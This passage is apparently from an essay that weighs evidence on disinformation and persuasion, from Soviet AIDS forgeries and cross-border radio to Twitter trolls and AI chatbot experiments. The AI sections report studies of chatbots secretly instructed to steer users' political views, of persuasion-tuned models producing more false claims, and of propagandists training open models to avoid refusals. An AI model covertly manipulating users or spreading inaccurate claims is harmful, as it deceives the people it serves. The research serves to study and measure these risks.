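The most serious charge against the campaign is that it killed people. South Africa is the usual example, because about a fifth of its adults had HIV when Thabo Mbeki became president in 1999, and his government delayed the use of effective drugs in state clinics. His health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, called the drugs poison and recommended garlic and beetroot. Selvage and Nehring report an estimate that the delay caused about 333,000 additional deaths, roughly one in seven of the 2.4 million AIDS deaths during Mbeki's time in office.

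Most of those deaths don't trace back to the KGB. Mbeki followed Peter Duesberg, an American biologist who argued that HIV was harmless and didn't cause AIDS. Segal's theory that HIV was made as a weapon required the virus to be harmful. The Segals recommended safer sex, and one of their German followers toured South Africa with local communists, demanding that the government provide AIDS drugs immediately. Selvage and Nehring write that belief in HIV as a weapon influenced Tshabalala-Msimang's search for alternative remedies, but they offer no evidence of where she got the idea.

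The campaign could also have led ordinary people to make choices that harmed their health. Nicoli Nattrass, a South African economist who studies AIDS, argues that people who think scientists made the virus, or are covering up for those who did, have less reason to trust scientists' advice about condoms, tests and medicine. Studies in the United States and South Africa find that people with such beliefs are more likely to have unprotected sex, avoid testing and stop taking their drugs. On this basis, the Wilson Center article holds the KGB and the Stasi at least partly responsible for the resulting deaths.

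These studies compare believers with non-believers at one point in time, so they can't show that the belief caused the behaviour. Distrust of doctors may lead someone both to believe the rumour and to refuse a test, and that person might have refused even if nobody had ever claimed that the virus was made at Fort Detrick.

The best evidence suggests that South Africans got such beliefs from their own country's politics. In *AIDS Conspiracy Beliefs and Unsafe Sex in Cape Town*, Grebe and Nattrass (2012) studied young adults in the city who had been small children or not yet born when the KGB gave up its campaign. Among African men, the odds of believing conspiracy theories about the origin of AIDS were seven times higher for those who trusted Tshabalala-Msimang more than her successor. Among African women, the odds were three times higher for those who had never heard of the Treatment Action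 Campaign, the group that fought Mbeki's policy. African women who believed the theories had half the odds of using a condom, after adjusting for other differences.

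## What broadcasts and troll accounts did to opinions and votes

The AIDS surveys had no comparison group. Economists and political scientists have found such groups elsewhere, mostly where a broadcast reached some villages but hills or distance kept it from others. The stations in these studies broadcast openly, so the results don't transfer directly to forgeries or front groups.

### Measuring persuasion with a comparison group

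Raw differences in votes are hard to compare across studies, because one message may reach nearly everybody and another only a few people, many of whom already agree with it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, put a range of studies on a common scale by working out a persuasion rate for each:

*f* = 100 × (*yT* − *yC*) / (*eT* − *eC*) × 1 / (1 − *y0*)

*T* is the group that had access to the message, and *C* is the comparison group. In each group, *y* is the share of people who take the action, such as voting for a party, and *e* is the share the message reached. *y0* is the share who would take the action without the message.

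The formula assumes that, in both groups, a message persuades the same fraction *f* of the people it reaches who wouldn't otherwise have acted. The share of a group that acts is then *y0* + *e* × *f* × (1 − *y0*). Subtracting the comparison group's share from the other group's cancels the first *y0*, and the result can be solved for *f*.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow illustrate the persuasion rate with a mailing that urges people to vote. Turnout is just one percentage point higher in the targeted group, but only 10% of that group received the mailing, and 80% would have voted without it. Out of every 1,000 people targeted, 100 received the mailing, and 20 of those would not otherwise have voted. The extra point of turnout is 10 people, so the mailing persuaded 10 of the 20 people it could have persuaded, a rate of 50%.

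These are some of the rates they calculated for real messages.

| Message | Action | Share acting, with message | Share acting, comparison group | Difference in exposure | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent television, Russia, 1999 | Voting for parties opposed to Vladimir Putin | 17.0% | 10.7% | 47 points | 7.7% |
| Fox News on cable, US, 2000 | Voting Republican | 56.4% | 56.0% | 3.7 points | 11.6% |
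| Free *Washington Post* subscription, Virginia, 2005 | Voting Democratic | 67.2% | 56.0% | 94 points | 19.5% |
| Surprising newspaper endorsement, Denver, 2000 | Supporting Al Gore | 55.1% | 52.0% | 100 points | 6.5% |
| Unsurprising endorsement, *New York Times*, 2000 | Supporting Al Gore | 75.5% | 75.0% | 100 points | 2.0% |
| Doorstep reminder to vote, New Haven, 1998 | Voting at all | 47.2% | 44.8% | 27.9 points | 15.6% |
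| Posted reminder to vote, New Haven, 1998 | Voting at all | 42.8% | 42.2% | Assumed to be 100 points | 1.0% |

The first three rates are lower than the columns alone would give because they also account for people who didn't vote. The Fox News rate is fragile because it comes from dividing a very small difference in votes by a very small difference in viewing. The two endorsements are more relevant to disinformation. Voters responded about three times as strongly to the one they hadn't expected from that newspaper, which suggests why a propagandist would rather speak through someone who seems to have no stake in the matter.

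Researchers calculating persuasion rates seldom know *y0* and usually use *yC* instead. If some of the comparison group also received the message, *yC* includes people it persuaded, so the calculation undercounts the people left to persuade and overstates the rate. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, a peer-reviewed article on the method, finds that the usual measure often overstates the true rate. The formula also gives only the net effect, so a broadcast that won over 5% of its audience and drove another 5% to the other side would have a rate near zero.

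### Stations that moved votes

The Russian figure in the table comes from the parliamentary election of December 1999. NTV, the only national television channel independent of the government, reached about three-quarters of the population. Its coverage depended largely on transmitters inherited from an old educational channel, not on where its potential supporters lived. In *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011), Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya compared areas with and without the signal and estimated that NTV cut the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points, added 6.3 points to the combined vote of the main opposition parties and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. Viewers were also more likely to vote for the opposition than their stated intentions a month earlier suggested.

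These are very large effects for a few months of television, partly because the government's party was only months old and few voters had a settled opinion of it. NTV also gave voters news that the other national channels left out. The study's main weakness is that areas with good reception differed from areas without it, so the result depends on how well the researchers adjusted for those differences.

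Russian state television's analogue signal reached across the border into Ukraine, where the terrain gave some settlements a clear picture while their neighbours got nothing. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) used this variation to study how the broadcasts affected Ukraine's presidential and parliamentary elections of 2014, held just after Russia annexed Crimea. It combined precinct results with a survey of what individuals watched, thought and voted for. Pro-Russian candidates and parties did substantially better where people could receive Russian television. The survey indicated that the broadcasts had changed people's attitudes, not merely brought existing supporters to the polls.

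The average combines two different reactions. Voters in places that had previously backed pro-Russian candidates moved further towards Russia, while those who were already hostile either didn't change or moved away from it. There was a net gain because of the region's political make-up. As an invented example, suppose a station wins over 5% of sympathisers and loses 5% of everyone else. In a district where 70% are sympathisers, the sponsor gains 3.5 points and loses 1.5, a net gain of two points. In a district where 30% are sympathisers, the same programmes produce a net loss of two points.

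Peisakhin and Rozenas's evidence is therefore hard to extend to the rest of Ukraine, let alone to Western Europe, where Russia has fewer sympathisers. It also comes from a region next to a war, at a time when people were following the news closely. Still, of these studies, theirs is the closest to a modern Russian information campaign, and it shows that viewers do not simply ignore a channel with an obvious slant.

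### Broadcasts that worked against the broadcaster

Serbian public radio had an effect in Croatia that Serbian officials probably didn't want. After the two countries' war of 1991 to 1995, the station continued its nationalist programming for Serbian listeners. Its signal also reached some Croatian villages, where people easily understand spoken Serbian. To find out which ones, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012), in *Cross-border Media and Nationalism*, took a portable receiver to the centre of each of 139 villages near the border. The station was clear enough to listen to in only 16 of them.

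In the 2007 parliamentary election, extreme Croatian nationalist parties won about 2.3 percentage points more of the vote in Croatian villages that received Serbian radio than the roughly 5.7% they would otherwise have won there. Graffiti insulting Serbs was also roughly twice as common in those villages. The broadcasts seem to have reminded Croats of what they disliked about their former enemy.

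To measure how many people listened, the researchers stopped 70 people in the streets of nine villages and found that listening to Serbian radio was 31 percentage points more common where the signal was good. Turnout was 56.2%, so the 2.3 points of vote share represent about 1.3% of all registered voters. Dividing that 1.3% by the 31-point difference in listening, and by the 94.3% of people who weren't already voting for these parties, gives a persuasion rate of 4.3%. A second method, based on calculated signal strength, gives 2.7%.

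The result depends heavily on that short street survey. If the true difference in listening were 20 points instead of 31, the first rate would be 6.7%, and if it were 40 points, the rate would be 3.4%. More than half the people in villages supposedly without reception said they could get Serbian radio, perhaps because their radios were better than the researchers'.

The finding that Serbian radio had some effect is firmer than the estimated rate. Hungarian radio, which few Croats can follow, made no difference to the vote. The pattern also held across 417 villages when the researchers estimated reception from maps and transmitter data. They then randomly assigned 80 Croatian students to hear 15 minutes of either Croatian stations alone or a mix of Croatian and Serbian stations. Those who heard the Serbian public station became more hostile to Serbs but not to Bosnians or Hungarians.

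The evidence from elections is less consistent. DellaVigna and colleagues tested reception in 2009 and 2010, two or three years after the vote. In a 2013 revision of the paper, they reported a similar effect in the 2011 election but only limited evidence of one in 2003, for which the data were worse. The effect also shrank when they allowed for the possibility that transmitter locations were related to Croatian nationalism.

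According to the revision, Croats tuned in mainly for non-political programmes, including singers from the old Yugoslavia whose music they seldom heard in public at home. The East German army had also put pop music on German Soldiers' Radio to attract listeners. The music did expose Croats to the political content, but that content repelled some of them.

Most East Germans could watch West German television, but the signal didn't reach the area around Dresden, in the south-east. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Kern and Hainmueller compared people with and without access, using East German surveys from the regime's last years that had been secret at the time. People with access to Western television were more satisfied with life in East Germany and with its government, the opposite of what we would expect if uncensored news undermines dictatorships. Kern and Hainmueller think they used it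 mostly as entertainment, which made a dull life easier to bear.

Dresden may have differed from the rest of East Germany in ways unrelated to television, and East Germans had reasons to be careful when a state institute asked about politics. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a broadcast's influence by the size of its audience, which was enormous for West German television.

Some broadcasts changed what people did without changing what they wanted. During the Second World War, the BBC broadcast to German-occupied Italy, where its signal strength varied from month to month because sunspots affect how radio waves travel through the upper atmosphere. *War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020) compared these changes with the record of resistance attacks and found that the BBC strongly increased political violence, mainly by helping resistance groups coordinate.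 It had no lasting effect on motivating the population against the regime. A persuasion rate doesn't separate these two effects, although a propagandist needs to change people's minds to start a movement but not to help an existing one.

### Four tweets a day

The Internet Research Agency's use of accounts posing as Americans is the best-studied covert campaign of the internet era. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) draws on YouGov surveys of nearly 1,500 Americans, who were interviewed in April 2016, in October 2016 and again shortly after the presidential election. They had agreed to share their Twitter account details, so the researchers could use the accounts each person followed to work out which of the agency's posts could have appeared in their feed.

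About 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure. People who called themselves strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many of the agency's posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four posts a day from the agency, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from American politicians.

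The researchers then checked whether people with more of these posts in their feeds voted differently from people with fewer, or changed their views differently between surveys. They found no meaningful relationship with attitudes, polarisation or voting. Because exposure wasn't random, some other difference between the groups could in principle have hidden an effect. But the likeliest bias should have made the posts look more persuasive than they were, because many Republicans who had doubts about Donald Trump in the spring came round to him by November, and they were the people most likely to see the agency's posts.

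The study has clearer limits elsewhere:

- It measured what could have appeared in a feed, and nobody knows which posts people read.
- It covered Twitter alone, while the agency also worked on Facebook and Instagram.
- The first survey took place in April 2016, so any effect before then would be part of the starting point.
- One per cent of 1,500 is 15 people, which is too few to say much about what heavy exposure does.
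- Small effects would have escaped it. With a sample this size, a simple comparison of how two halves voted has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Surveying the same people repeatedly narrows this considerably, but not to the fractions of a point that decide a very close state.

The study also couldn't detect effects that didn't come through voters' own feeds. In *Exposure to Russian Twitter Campaigns in 2016 Presidential Race Highly Concentrated*, an announcement by CSMaP, the New York University centre that co-ordinated the work, lead author Gregory Eady said it would be wrong to conclude that no other part of the campaign affected the election or Americans' faith in it. The hacked Democratic emails, for example, reached voters mainly through the press.

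Eady and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that these tweets converted large numbers of Americans, but it is much less informative about whether Russia's activities as a whole made any difference in 2016.

### What ordinary campaigning achieves

A null result for foreign trolls is easier to interpret alongside results for open political campaigns, which have better information about voters and far more money. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments in which American campaigns randomly chose whom to visit, call, mail or otherwise contact, and added nine experiments of their own. Their best estimate was that contact had zero average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election.

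Researchers found two exceptions. Campaigns could persuade people when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify voters who might care. Campaigning long before election day could also persuade people when researchers measured the effect straight away, but that effect faded.

This is consistent with the 15.6% persuasion rate for doorstep reminders in the table. The New Haven canvassers asked people to turn out to vote, which most people already think they should do. Persuading someone to change sides is a different task, and a high rate for turnout doesn't predict success at it.

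The same two researchers later qualified the finding in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* (2022). In experiments during the 2020 presidential race, messages about Joe Biden moved voters more than messages about Trump did. Voters already knew a great deal about Trump, so they learned little from another message. The average of zero is therefore a good starting point for a presidential race between famous candidates, but a worse one for a referendum on an obscure question or a contest between unknown candidates. NTV's large effect in 1999 fits the same explanation, since voters were judging a party that had barely existed a few months before.

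### Why a channel people follow differs from a stranger's post

Studies of foreign or independent broadcasts found persuasion rates of roughly 3% to 8%, while studies of tweets and most campaign contact found no detectable effect. Part of the gap may arise because researchers are more likely to write up chance differences in who could receive a broadcast when those differences turn out to have affected opinions or votes. But differences in reach and audience explain much of the gap, even if a tweet and a broadcast are equally persuasive to the people who encounter them.

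The share of the electorate that a message wins over is its reach, multiplied by the share of that audience who don't already agree, multiplied by the persuasion rate. Serbian radio added 31 percentage points of exposure in villages where about 94% of people weren't voting for the extreme nationalists, so at a persuasion rate of 5% it would win over about 1.5% of the electorate. If a troll network with the same persuasion rate reached 10% of voters, and nine in ten of those already supported its candidate, it would win over 0.05%, about a thirtieth as much.

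Comparing reach also understates how much longer radio listeners were exposed than Twitter users. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a figure of about 250 minutes of radio a day for a typical Croatian, and many people in the border region leave the radio on all day. A regular listener might hear the same theme hundreds of times in a year, while an American with four of the agency's tweets a day in a feed of many hundreds could have missed them all.

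People also have some reason to believe a channel they have chosen, or at least to keep listening. They know its presenters and can compare last month's reports with what happened. NTV viewers could also compare its reporting with that of the government's channels. Readers have none of this to go on when they see a stranger's post, and the stranger has only a sentence or two to persuade them before they move on. A canvasser has a few minutes, but voters know which side the canvasser represents.

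People who choose to follow a political channel tend to agree with it already, which makes it harder for propagandists to reach those who disagree. The Internet Research Agency's posts, for example, went mostly to strong Republicans. Music and entertainment attract a broader audience, including people who disagree, but these people may take offence at the politics or ignore it, as the Croatian and East German cases show.

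Russia's Internet Research Agency tried to build an audience among strangers. Some of its accounts posed for months as local activists or news outlets, and one that pretended to speak for Tennessee Republicans gained more than 100,000 followers. An AI persona can also hold a long conversation with each follower, which gets far more of that person's attention than a tweet does. But it still has to attract and keep followers who don't already agree with it.

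## What AI persuaders do to opinions

Unlike a tweet or a radio broadcast, an AI persona can answer a listener's objections. Since 2024, researchers have run large experiments to measure how much difference that makes. People's opinions move a lot when they agree to discuss politics with a model instructed to persuade them, but hardly move when the model has to work its argument into everyday conversation.

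### How the experiments work

Researchers recruit paid participants online and ask them to rate statements about a political issue, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign some participants to chat with a model instructed to argue for one side, and others to chat about something harmless. Afterwards, everyone rates the statements again. In a few studies, researchers follow up with participants weeks or months later.

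Because people are assigned at random, both groups start with much the same opinions. If one group ends at an average of 50 and the other at 60, the conversation probably caused the difference.

Researchers usually call this an effect of ten percentage points, which misleadingly suggests that 10% of people changed their minds. Everyone might instead have moved from 55 to 65 on the scale without anyone changing sides. "Scale points" is a clearer term.

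### Propaganda that people only read

The early experiments tested written text. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and his co-authors took articles from real covert foreign campaigns and had GPT-3 write articles making the same claims. About 24% of Americans who read no article agreed with the claims, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's persuasion rate was roughly 26%, several times the rates for radio and television. But the respondents had just read a whole article, often about something they had probably never considered, and had not been shown another view.

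GPT-3 was already old by then, and the DCWeekly survey later found similar results for articles that a real operation had published. Other researchers tested whether a model could be more persuasive by tailoring its text to the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 each participant's details to use in its messages. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones had no detectable advantage over the generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring or from letting people interact with the model.

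A much larger study has since overturned the finding about interaction. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 scale points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more than the message did. Earlier studies could easily have missed a difference of that size.

### What makes a model persuasive

The larger study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions to measure how much each contributed to persuasion.

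| Change | Effect before the change (scale points) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Instructions to supply facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
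| Tailoring to the individual | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The figure for computing power is a projection from the trend across all the models. Among commercial models alone, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness.

The persuasion training that worked used a second model, which the researchers trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the second model scored highest. Training a chatbot only to imitate successful conversations had no significant effect.

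With this method, a small open model that can run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist who does this would not face a company's refusals, but he would first need thousands of conversations with measured results, and no Cold War service had comparable data.

The small gain from tailoring is more surprising, since many people expected AI to be dangerous mainly because it could adapt to each person's psychology. The researchers tried three tailoring methods, one of which used nine pieces of personal and political information, and none added more than one point. Instructing the AI to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or ask sympathetic questions persuaded people less than instructing it to supply facts.

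The number of checkable claims seemed to matter most. Across the instructions the researchers compared, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more scale points of persuasion. This is a correlation, because they didn't vary the number of claims by itself, but it held across models, instructions and types of training.

### False claims as a by-product

An automated checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated about 81% of the claims accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that combining the best model, training, instructions and tailoring would produce an effect of about 16 scale points, or 26 among people who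 initially disagreed, and that about 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a co-author, told Science News that lies weren't "more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

A Cold War forger had to get a letter past an editor, but only the reader is there to catch a false claim in a private chat. In a later experiment, participants were about equally likely to think their partner had lied whatever share of the persuader's claims were false. An AI-run campaign could therefore mislead many people without anyone intending it to, and its false claims might never reach anybody able to correct them.

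### Candidates in real elections

Policy questions are easier to shift than views of famous politicians. Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, December 2025) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by about two to three scale points, and about a third of that remained a month later (summarised in Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). An experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs shifted opinions by more than ten points.

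A shift of two or three points is larger than the average political advertisement achieves, but far smaller than the same kind of conversation produces on a policy most people have hardly thought about. Ordinary campaign messages about Trump were similarly limited in their effect in 2020. Lin and colleagues also ran experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and Science News reports that the conversations moved people towards the candidate they liked less in both countries and in the United States.

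Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). That might have put them on guard, so a hidden persuader could do better. But they had also agreed to listen, and the people a hidden persuader targets may not listen.

The model won over opponents more easily than it roused existing supporters. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found a similar asymmetry on housing, immigration and economic policy: conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could make people more confident. Weakening people's confidence would be enough for many propagandists. Much Soviet disinformation was meant to discredit a government or an alliance, and doubt serves that purpose nearly as well as conversion.

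### Debating champions and canvassers

How much an intelligence service gains by replacing its agents with AI depends partly on whether AI persuades people better than a skilled human does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with five groups of people in typed conversations about ten British policy questions. The participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The debaters chose the questions, and the best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000.

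| Persuaders | Effect (scale points) | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their results improved so little that it could have been chance. None of the 275 human persuaders did better than the average AI conversation, once the researchers allowed for luck.

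The models' lead came from speed. Elite debaters wrote 54 words per message in about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and pace, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models did as well as the coached debaters.

The slowed-down model is the better guide to a covert operation, since a fake persona that sends 300 words instantly is unlikely to pass for a person for long. Participants also found the slower version more human. It was still as persuasive as a debating champion with extra coaching, and an operator could run thousands of copies at once. This is the strongest reason to think AI does more than lower the cost of writing.

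In a separate test, the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a canvasser increased the average donation by about 7p, and talking to the AI increased it by about 21p. This shows that AI can affect what people do as well as what they tell a survey, though the stakes were low and participants had only just received the money. The canvassers also had to type, without the voice and physical presence they normally use.

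### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All these conversations took place because the researchers arranged them. The closest test of a hidden campaign is Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one, including web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, when people had got used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

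- 1,422 people had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone.
- 1,106 people had the same chatbot without those instructions.
- 632 people also had the ordinary chatbot, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one conversation with a model that openly argued against their view.

The researchers gave the model secret instructions to mention basic income at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject came up naturally, for instance when someone asked about jobs or taxes. They chose the topic because it fits into many conversations and because few Americans have firm opinions on it.

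The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), enough to take someone from the middle of a group of 100 people to about 64th place. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 0.034, enough to reach 51st place. The researchers also treated one survey question as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. They estimated that the open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by one point. The margin of error on the hidden campaign's estimate was nearly three points either way, so it might have had no effect on votes.

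The open conversation's effect was close to what Hackenburg's experiments found. It moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

### Why the hidden campaign did so little

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everybody in the hidden-persuasion group to hear about basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and put suggested topics about money on the home page. After eight weeks of using the chatbot, 60% of the group had seen at least one mention, although the chatbot brought it up in only 3.4% of conversations.

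This rarity explains only part of the gap. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised a person's chance of hearing at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected opinion only through those arguments, the effect on people who heard one was about 0.034 divided by 0.51, or roughly 0.07 standard deviations. That is twice the average for the whole group, but a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

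The arguments that did appear were also much weaker. A typical hidden-persuasion conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in a typical open one. The AI often conceded the benefits of basic income before arguing against it. People who had asked about jobs or taxes were presumably thinking about their own questions.

Timing may explain some of the rest. The researchers surveyed people straight after the open conversation, but those in the hidden-persuasion group might have heard their last argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for an argument in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of hearing one was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the figure for the whole group. These people weren't a random sample, so the comparison is only suggestive.

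The same chatbot was more persuasive in a pilot with 4,423 people, in which researchers paid participants to discuss social media with it. The chatbot had secret instructions to present social media as good for mental health, and it moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a chatbot that gave a balanced account.

| What participants encountered | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
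| One open argument against their view of basic income | 0.36 |
| A hidden slant in a conversation the researchers had asked for | 0.17 |
| Hidden arguments about basic income, among people who heard at least one | 0.07 |
| Hidden arguments about basic income, whole group | 0.034 |

The pilot suggests that secrecy was less of an obstacle than getting people to talk about the right subject for long enough. Although the topics and methods were different, East German officers had the same difficulty with a radio station whose listeners wrote in about songs.

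Velez and colleagues found no sign that repetition makes up for weak messages. People whose earlier conversations suggested they would offer more openings for persuasion heard more than twice as many arguments, and their opinions shifted no further. But the people who heard the most averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations, and the margin of error was larger than the campaign's whole effect, so the experiment can't show what 50 such conversations would do.

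The hidden-persuasion group was slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. Participants had agreed to take part in a study that might include persuasive material, so ordinary users might have noticed less. A company that tried harder to persuade its users would lose more of them and leave more evidence for outside testers to find.

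The experiment gave the persuader control of a chatbot that people already used every day, an advantage that a foreign intelligence service would rarely have. But the researchers gave the chatbot only mild instructions, did not train it to persuade, and did not plant biased sources for it to cite. They acknowledge that a determined company might persuade people more effectively.

### How far the results carry

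In the experiments that found large effects, the researchers paid people for their attention. Conversations in the 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes, while most people rarely discuss politics with a chatbot for even one minute. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote. For their own study, Velez and colleagues invited almost five million voters, and only 4,423 enrolled.

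Participants in most of these studies also heard only one side. In an election, the other party can use the same models, and people still hear opposing arguments from friends, newspapers and rival advertisements after the chat ends. Opponents can also try to discredit the model. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT, and a short warning that the model was biased made it less persuasive. Such a warning would offer little protection against a persona that people take for a neighbour, because they wouldn't know a model was involved.

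Better models can persuade more, but these limits still apply. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive, but they were also among the least likely to write state propaganda in tests by Quelle and colleagues, so propagandists may not be able to use the most persuasive model.

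Effects also fade. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the longest follow-up, participants in the contest with debaters and canvassers answered the same questions again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 scale points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The extra generosity to Save the Children disappeared within about four and a half months.

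Velez and colleagues cancelled the follow-up that would have shown how long the 21-point shift lasted. If it faded as Hackenburg's effects did, it would have fallen from 0.36 standard deviations to about 0.14 after a month and 0.05 after ten months, not far above the hidden campaign's effect. A lasting effect of 1.9 points from a single 14-minute conversation still suggests that participants weren't just saying what the researchers wanted to hear. Because the effects fade, a campaign would have to reach people shortly before a vote or keep going back to them, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated long conversations add up.

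A change in a survey answer is also not the same as a vote. The 21 points come from a hypothetical ballot on a subject that most people had seldom discussed, where a small change in opinion could switch many people's answers. Many voters in a presidential race chose a side long before, and most of them would stay on it after moving two or three points on the scale. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated, and in which conversations full of facts were less effective at getting people to act politically. So the method that changes opinions most may not be the best one for getting people to vote.

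## Did any campaign change a decision or an election?

People who argue that active measures changed events most often cite six cases. The strongest Cold War case among them didn't depend on changing anyone's mind.

### The vote that saved Willy Brandt

In the spring of 1972, East Germany's leaders wanted to keep the West German chancellor, Willy Brandt, in office. Brandt, a Social Democrat, had signed treaties with Moscow and Warsaw that parliament had not yet ratified. He was also working towards a treaty with East Germany, which hoped it would bring international recognition. Several deputies had left Brandt's coalition, and on 27 April the opposition Christian Democrats forced a vote to replace him with their leader, Rainer Barzel.

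Barzel needed 249 votes and got 247. He had expected to win, according to Grau's *Auf der Suche nach den fehlenden Stimmen 1972* (2009), because his parliamentary group had 246 members and he hoped for four more votes from deputies who had quit the governing parties or fallen out with them. Three deputies abstained in the secret ballot. If all three were among the 250 he was counting on, their abstentions explain why he got 247.

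A year later Julius Steiner, a former Christian Democratic backbencher, told *Der Spiegel* that he had abstained. He then said that Karl Wienand, a Social Democratic whip, had paid him 50,000 marks. Newspapers reported that Steiner had put that sum in a Bonn bank the day after the vote and bought three cars. A parliamentary inquiry held 49 sessions and heard 50 witnesses but couldn't establish whether Wienand had bribed him. In 1977 a court fined Steiner for giving the inquiry false evidence about Wienand.

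After 1990, Markus Wolf, the former head of East Germany's HVA, wrote in his memoirs that he had provided 50,000 marks from his service's funds to buy Steiner's vote. But Münkel (2013) points out in *Kampagnen, Spione, geheime Kanäle* that one vote was not enough. With Steiner's support, Barzel would have had 248. The Stasi changed the result only if it bought at least two votes that Barzel would otherwise have received.

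The most likely second vote was Leo Wagner's. He was a whip for the Christian Democrats' Bavarian sister party and was always short of money. According to federal prosecutors, a journalist working for HVA/X offered him a large sum to withhold his vote. Investigators in a separate fraud case later found that Wagner had received 50,000 marks from an unknown source in 1972. In June 1973, Wagner presented the motion to set up the inquiry into Steiner.

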